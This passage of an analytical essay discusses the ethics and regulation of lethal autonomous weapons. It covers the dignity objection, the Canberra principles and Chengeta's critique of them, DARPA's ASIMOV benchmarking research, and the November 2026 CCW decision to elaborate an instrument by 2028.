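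Sparrow accepts that machines may be able to identify lawful targets in restricted settings, such as combat against aircraft, tanks or ships. His argument from dignity draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that whatever we do to other people, even in war, we must do to them as persons. On this view, soldiers who kill an enemy must recognise what makes him a legitimate target and allow for the possibility that he is not one. Sparrow argues that this relationship is missing when a machine chooses, because "in some fundamental sense there is no one who decides" whether the target should live or die.

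Sparrow also sees a problem with this argument. If the machine is only a tool, the relationship that matters is between the victim and the officer who launched it. That officer does not know who will die, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates. Sparrow therefore appeals to convention instead. Whether an act degrades a prisoner or desecrates a corpse depends partly on what people take it to express, and he believes most people feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses deep disrespect for human life. He admits that this makes the case much weaker than critics of the weapons might like, but still thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty.

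An argument from convention depends on how many people share the convention. The ICRC cites a 2017 Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries, in which 56 per cent opposed autonomous weapons and 24 per cent supported them. Opposition ranged from 69 per cent in Russia to 31 per cent in India. People may oppose the weapons for reasons other than dignity, but in another 2017 survey that covered dignity, the American public and Dutch defence ministry staff showed a similar level of concern about its loss. The convention therefore has wide support, though perhaps not everywhere.

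Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two political scientists who favour a ban, argue in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that campaigners should put dignity first. Campaigners usually object that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants. Rosert and Sauer accept that this is true for now but warn that technical progress could make the objection obsolete. The objection also implies that using the weapons on combatants is acceptable, and it could lead to restrictions, such as limiting the weapons to the high seas, rather than a ban. Rosert and Sauer hold that combatants have dignity too, and that a machine reduces anyone it kills to a data point. They add that a society that no longer bears the moral burden of killing may lose touch with its humanitarian norms.

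Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit who has done humanitarian work in conflict-affected parts of Nigeria, argues that when an autonomous weapon kills, nobody consciously chooses that death or feels its weight, even if someone ordered the weapon into action earlier. He regards accuracy as secondary. He wants a treaty to prohibit any autonomous weapon designed to target people and to regulate the others strictly, which is close to the Campaign's policy. His description would also fit a Mk 46 torpedo, since nobody aboard the helicopter decides to kill a particular crew at the moment the torpedo hits. The difference would have to be that the torpedo's target is a vessel, although the people inside it die as well.

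### Baker's answer

In his essay for The Strategy Bridge, Baker says he aims only to show how awkward the dignity objection is, not to refute it, but he does raise some doubts about it. He quotes the philosopher Remy Debes, who found that "dignity" hardly ever had its modern moral meaning in English before the twentieth century, and that neither the French revolutionaries nor the campaigners against slavery relied on it. Baker also observes that nobody has convincingly explained how autonomous weapons violate dignity in a way that other weapons do not. China's written submissions to the UN experts included essentially all the objections in the ICRC's report except the dignity objection.

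Rosert and Sauer reply that many important concepts are vague, including proportionality and unnecessary suffering, on which the law of war already depends. The concept's short history is also a weak objection. The word "genocide" dates only from the 1940s, but that doesn't make the crime less serious.

Baker's main argument is about optionally autonomous weapons, which can run by themselves or under remote control. He expects armed forces to prefer them. If such a weapon killed someone, outsiders would usually be unable to tell which mode it was in, so they could only say that it might have violated the person's dignity. Baker accepts that a hidden violation is still a violation, just as a peeping Tom violates his victim's privacy even if nobody catches him. But he thinks that if most violations were invisible, dignity would be an "uncomfortably ethereal basis" for regulating something as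 crude as violence in war.

After the concession about the peeping Tom, the argument is mainly about enforcement. Inspectors can dig up and count landmines, but they could rarely tell from the wreckage whether a drone's operator had switched it to autonomous mode. Other laws of war have the same problem. If a pilot bombs a hospital, investigators have to work out from orders, records and witnesses whether the pilot knew what the building was. Armies could keep records of when a weapon was in autonomous mode. Baker is right that a ban would be hard to verify, particularly if only the army that used the weapon held those records.

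Baker also argues that the laws and ethics of war are pragmatic and deal "almost exclusively" with physical harm and suffering. Following the political scientist Valerie Morkevičius, he warns that rules of war based on lofty ideals tend to lead to pacifism, while states are more likely to obey pragmatic rules.

But the law of war also protects dignity. Article 3 of all four Geneva Conventions of 1949 prohibits "outrages upon personal dignity, in particular humiliating and degrading treatment". Guards who humiliated a prisoner would break this rule even if they did him no physical harm. Sparrow adds the example of mutilating a corpse, which is a war crime even though the dead cannot suffer. It remains a crime if nobody finds out, so the law already forbids some invisible violations of dignity.

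These rules do not refute Baker's claim, since he wrote "almost exclusively". They also protect people out of the fight, whereas the dignity objection is mostly about combatants still in it. The law allows soldiers to kill such combatants in horrible ways, including some that leave them to die of burns. The ICRC acknowledges that earlier debates about restricting weapons focused on the weapons' effects, while the worry about dignity also concerns how someone is chosen to die. Rosert and Sauer likewise concede that dignity is less central in the law of war, and suggest that states may have to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. A ban based on dignity would therefore extend an existing principle to a new area.

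Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, agrees with Baker that they are not a special case. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), she concludes that they can violate dignity in several ways but that other weapons do too. She advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, goes further and calls the distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons "illusory". It argues that if an army could permissibly send soldiers, but machines would kill fewer civilians, sending the machines would be consistent with respect.

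Anthony Pfaff, a retired colonel who teaches ethics at the US Army War College, develops a similar argument in *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, published in The Strategy Bridge. People who follow a policy can be said to act for someone's sake if the policy sometimes benefits that person and never makes them worse off. More precise machines could meet this condition for civilians. It is harder to meet for enemy soldiers, because a soldier whom a human enemy would have spared is worse off facing a machine. Pfaff himself says that humans can feel mercy and choose not to kill someone they would be allowed to kill.

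## Rules for use instead of a ban

Besides arguing against a ban, Baker has worked on rules for using autonomous weapons and on ways to test them. In April 2019 he convened the Canberra Working Group, eleven scholars and practitioners who met in that city to discuss possible good practice. According to the group's *Author profile* on E-International Relations (E-IR), an academic website, Baker sat on its steering group with Erin Hahn, Peter Lee and Ian MacLeod. The other members included Valerie Morkevičius, whose work Baker had drawn on in his essay about dignity. The group was independent of any state and called its work a starting point for further development. E-IR published the resulting principles in April 2020.

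### The Montreux model

The Canberra group took its method from the Montreux Document, a guide for states that use private military companies. According to the group's introduction on E-IR, the UN set up a working group on mercenaries in 2005, but years of diplomacy failed to produce a ban on private military contractors. The Swiss government and the ICRC then brought together a group of states and experts, and deliberately left out the question of whether armies should use contractors at all. The participants restated the existing law and described good practice for states that did use contractors. The guide is not a treaty, but the Canberra group considers it very influential.

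The group likewise took no position on whether developing or using autonomous weapons is acceptable. It used the comparison with mercenaries as a way for people who disagree about the weapons to write rules together, whereas Baker uses it for a different purpose in his own arguments.

The group saw three possible outcomes at the CCW: a preemptive ban, a binding treaty that limited the weapons without banning them, or a stalemate. It thought a ban unlikely because none of the major powers had indicated support for one. Talks at The Hague in 1922–23 and in Geneva in 1932–34 had failed to outlaw aerial bombing because the interests of the big industrial countries prevailed. The group added that nobody had ever uninvented a major military technology, citing nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. If the CCW talks ended in stalemate, agreed good practice "might be the only practical way ahead".

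The history of weapons bans is less discouraging than the group suggests. Most states have renounced chemical and biological weapons by treaty, even though the knowledge of how to make them remains. The group mentions one successful preemptive ban, on blinding lasers, which states agreed by consensus in 1995 under the CCW itself. It also notes that the United States never joined the landmine treaty but announced in 2014 that it would observe its terms everywhere except the Korean Peninsula. A ban can therefore influence a major power that stays outside it, though not reliably, since American policy on landmines has changed more than once since then.

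### The six principles

The Canberra principles are separate from the eleven guiding principles that states adopted at the UN in 2019. In E-IR's *Guiding Principles for the Development and Use of LAWS*, the group sets out six:

- *International humanitarian law applies.* Designers must make the weapons so that people can operate them in a way that carries out the commander's intent.
- *Humans are responsible.* Nobody can delegate responsibility to technology. People answer for the effects they intend and for unintended effects that were foreseeable.
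- *Reasonable foreseeability applies.* Nobody can prevent every bad outcome in war, but those who develop and deploy the weapons must account for what they could reasonably foresee, including an attack's knock-on effects.
- *Use should enhance control over outcomes.* Armies should want autonomy because it allows decisions at least as good at a faster pace, or because other forms of control are unavailable.
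- *Command accountability applies.* Armies must fit the weapons into the procedures by which commanders already control force.
- *Appropriate use depends on context.* The greater the risk to civilians, the more senior the officer who must authorise the weapon. Users must also limit how long it runs on its own, so that the risk stays within what they can reasonably foresee.

The principle about context resembles MADOC, Baker's standard under which control rises with the risk of unjustified harm. But a general's approval doesn't give anyone more control over a weapon after launch. The time limit does more to increase control and also helps with the responsibility gap. If soldiers may release a weapon only for as long as they can foresee its behaviour, an officer who exceeds that time is at fault for what follows. The group does not say how to work out the limit for a particular weapon.

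In an appendix, the group compares the preflight checks for a bomber with those for a remotely piloted aircraft, and expects an autonomous version to need nearly the same checks. That is plausible for an aircraft with fixed software, but less so for one that learns.

### Chengeta's critique

Thompson Chengeta, an international lawyer then at the University of Southampton, answered the group in the same E-IR series. Chengeta is the Africa lead and a spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to HCSS's *GC REAIM Commissioner*. Chengeta may have taken on this role later, since E-IR's *Author profile* mentions the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an expert body that works closely with the Campaign, but not the Campaign itself. Baker and Chengeta have both been members of the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons.

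Otherwise, Baker and the Campaign seem to have argued mostly in writing. UNSW held a public discussion of a ban in the month the Canberra group met, but Baker was not among the speakers announced in UNSW's *Is now the time to ban lethal autonomous weapons systems?* (2019), who were Toby Walsh, the philosopher Jessica Whyte and Matilda Byrne, a specialist in international security.

Chengeta commends the attempt to get past the deadlock but thinks the Montreux model suits mercenaries better than weapons. Mercenaries can obey the law of war whether or not states approve of hiring them, so states could write rules for them without settling the question of approval. With autonomous weapons, the legality of the weapon itself is in dispute. If a weapon is unlawful by nature, no rule can make its use legitimate, so Chengeta wants states to settle whether these weapons are lawful first.

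The group could reply that it set aside whether the weapons are acceptable, not whether they are lawful, and that its first principle already rules out unlawful use. Chengeta accepts that acceptability and lawfulness are different questions. But the group tells designers to build weapons that carry out the commander's intent, and it doesn't say what should happen to weapons that don't. Chengeta wants a treaty to prohibit those weapons, because nobody can just trust that no state will build one.

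Chengeta also disputes the group's claim that it is "erroneous" to speak of delegating responsibility to a weapon. The group reasons that machines are not moral agents and can only follow their programming. Chengeta agrees that machines cannot make ethical choices, but argues that people can wrongly leave those choices to them. If a machine makes all the critical decisions without human control, its users have delegated those judgements. Chengeta would therefore write that responsibility "should not" be delegated, and would outlaw weapons whose design has that effect.

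The group and Chengeta are partly addressing different problems. The group means, rightly, that a commander cannot escape blame by pointing to the machine. Chengeta worries that a commander may be fully answerable for an attack in which nobody weighed the civilian harm against the military gain, an omission that punishing the commander afterwards does not correct.

On the principle about context, Chengeta uses the international panel's distinction between control in use and control by design. Chengeta accepts that control in use depends on context, but wants a minimum standard for design as well. States already review new weapons for legality, and they could check them against such a standard. They might, for example, reject a weapon that its users could not confine to a set area, before any commander had to decide whether to use it.

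Deciding how high to set the minimum is harder. Chengeta, like Caldwell, regards proportionality as a human judgement, and adds that humans must keep making that judgement and taking precautions throughout an attack. On this view, existing law already forbids designs that prevent humans from doing so. Applied strictly, this standard would rule out the Mk 46 torpedo. A standard that permitted the torpedo would have to take into account the type of target and the location, so the rules on design would again depend on context.

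### How much disagreement remains

Chengeta denies that the Campaign wants a blanket ban on autonomy. The example treaty it drafted would prohibit weapons with "unbridled autonomy" in choosing and attacking targets, and include rules for the lawful use of autonomy. Scientific American quotes Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded ICRAC, as saying that campaigners had lobbied for meaningful human control over all weapons, not for a complete ban on a technical capability.

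Baker and Chengeta both reject a ban if it means outlawing every weapon that selects its own targets. Both want humans to remain responsible and more control where civilians are at greater risk. Chengeta goes further and calls the distinction between a ban and a binding legal instrument artificial.

The Campaign's present policy would prohibit weapons that target people, even under human control, but the Canberra principles would not. The principles are also voluntary. Some restate law that already binds armies, but an army could ignore the rest, such as the limit on running time, without breaking any new rule. The remaining dispute is therefore about whether states should prohibit some designs and targets in advance or leave the decision to commanders in each case.

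### Measuring ethical readiness

Commanders who decide case by case need to know how a particular weapon will behave in a particular setting. Baker's recent research is about measuring this. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). UNSW won one of the contracts, and the others went to Lockheed Martin, Saab, a research centre of the arms maker RTX, and three technology companies.

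ASIMOV's contractors are trying to quantify how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. They do this by simulating many versions of a scenario at increasing levels of difficulty. ASIMOV does not build weapons. In January 2025 UNSW announced that Baker would lead its project, *Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, with colleagues in computing and law and a team from Arizona State University. Baker said that international discussion of the ethics had so far been "at a level of generality", whereas this project would evaluate specific systems.

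Following the commander's intent is a key part of what DARPA wants to measure. A commander may intend something unlawful, so a good benchmark would have to score obedience and ethics separately. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, admits that "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible".

The same contract may have funded *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, a 2025 paper by Akay, Tolley and Abbass. Baker is not an author, but the three work at the UNSW Canberra computing school that takes part in his project. They acknowledge support from the US Department of Defense under a subcontract to UNSW but do not name ASIMOV.

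A simulation can present a weapon with far more choices than people could judge one by one. Akay and colleagues would have people approve the ethical measures beforehand and choose among the final options afterwards. In between, the computer would set how much each measure counts. They assume someone has already found acceptable ways to measure qualities such as proportionality.

Their method gives less weight to a measure that hardly varies, because it does little to distinguish the options. For example, casualties count for less if they are high in every scenario. That makes sense for ranking options, but a commander also needs to know when every option is unacceptable.

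Akay and colleagues write that a measure should count for less if it varies equally under every option, but one of their formulas seems to contradict this aim. For each measure, they calculate *p*, each option's share of the total variance, and then the entropy of those shares, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. Entropy is highest when the shares are equal, so the formula gives the most weight to a measure that varies equally under every option.

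Akay and colleagues tried three weighting methods on synthetic data for two scenarios, one in which protecting friendly troops was prominent and one that was more ethically complex. The two methods that used only the data favoured using the weapon in the troop-protection scenario. The third, which included an expert's expectations, gave proportionality 93 per cent of the weight and favoured the ethically complex scenario. Proportionality received so much weight because the simulated results differed more from the expert's expectations, not because the expert ranked it higher. Akay and colleagues take the reversal as evidence that human judgement should be part of the process.

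Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) produced a more practical result in *REBAR*. They also had DARPA funding, and several of them work for Kitware, one of the ASIMOV contractors. They broke down five Pentagon principles for AI (that it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) into 135 things a simulation can record, such as whether a drone detects a certain vehicle. They then had a simulated drone search for military targets in 215 settings, varying how well the targets were concealed and how many civilians were nearby.

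The drone was good at telling enemies from civilians and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in easy settings. Diller and colleagues conclude that it should not operate where civilians are likely to be present. This supports Baker's case for testing specific systems, because a test of target recognition alone would not have revealed the fault.

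An officer who looked only at a drone's score could still mistake a failure for an improvement. A drone earns more points for passing harder tests, but the easiest test it passes sets its overall score. In a worked example, failing an easy test raises a drone's score from 30 to 50, while a separate confidence figure falls from 100 to 66 per cent. Diller and colleagues also acknowledge that simulation cannot show whether a physical kill switch is reliable.

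Asaro told The New Republic that a computer can practise something billions of times, but that ethics "isn't quantitative" and people develop moral character over a lifetime by sometimes making poor decisions and learning from them. Rebecca Crootof, then a visiting scholar at DARPA, told the magazine that the agency did not necessarily think a computer could capture ethics. She said it would be useful to show more definitively whether one could.

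Asaro's objection is a good one against the claim that a machine has moral character, but a benchmark does not need that claim. Testers can count how often a drone marks a target beside bystanders without supposing that it has a conscience. They cannot determine by counting how many bystanders' lives a radar is worth, and Akay and colleagues leave measuring proportionality to future work. Crootof's reply depends on whether DARPA would accept a negative answer. Klausutis expects the programme to help build "essential benchmarks" even if it misses some of its goals, which largely rules out the conclusion that no such benchmark can work.

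A philosopher whose team failed to win a contract also complained to the magazine that a company was being paid to work out the ethics of weapons it would make. Asaro responded that contractors set the ethical terms for their weapons anyway. DARPA plans to make the work and tools public, which would at least let outsiders look for faults in the scoring.

### The UN decision of November 2026

While researchers worked on tests, states continued to discuss a treaty. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". By September 2026 more than 70 states considered the work a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The CCW's members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide what to do next.

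Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), citing Politico, adds Britain, South Korea, Japan and Turkey to the states that resisted. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, while Russia blocked formal negotiations throughout the week.

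Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night of the talks from the viewpoint of a treaty supporter. Most states had wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but gradually gave this up to get Russia and the United States to agree. At about two in the morning, the draft still included negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected, and by half past three that phrase was gone and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and left open whether it would be binding.

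The Canberra group's expectations were largely right. It thought a stalemate likely enough to plan for, and it expected that major powers would not accept a ban. The experts now have an instrument to work on instead of its elements, which is a small step forward. But the conference did not agree on voluntary good practice either, so the deadlock also delayed the kind of rules the group preferred.

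The deadlock doesn't show that a ban would be unjustified either, because the consensus rule lets one country block a good proposal as easily as a bad one. The result is mainly an argument against that rule. Switzerland and the ICRC produced the Montreux Document with willing states, and supporters of a treaty could use the same approach, as supporters of the landmine treaty did. Chengeta pointed out in 2020 that a treaty outside the CCW was possible. According to Reuters, some observers and former military officers said after the conference that states should be prepared to consider one.

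The group's better argument is that such a treaty would not bind the United States or Russia, two of the countries developing the weapons. Chengeta replies that states should make the right law even if the great powers will not join. The Canberra principles would not bind those powers either, although governments may find them easier to accept because they require less. Delay also hurts supporters of a ban, because by 2028 it may be too late for a ban to be preemptive. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that forces have already used drones that strike independently in a few conflicts, though not yet widely.
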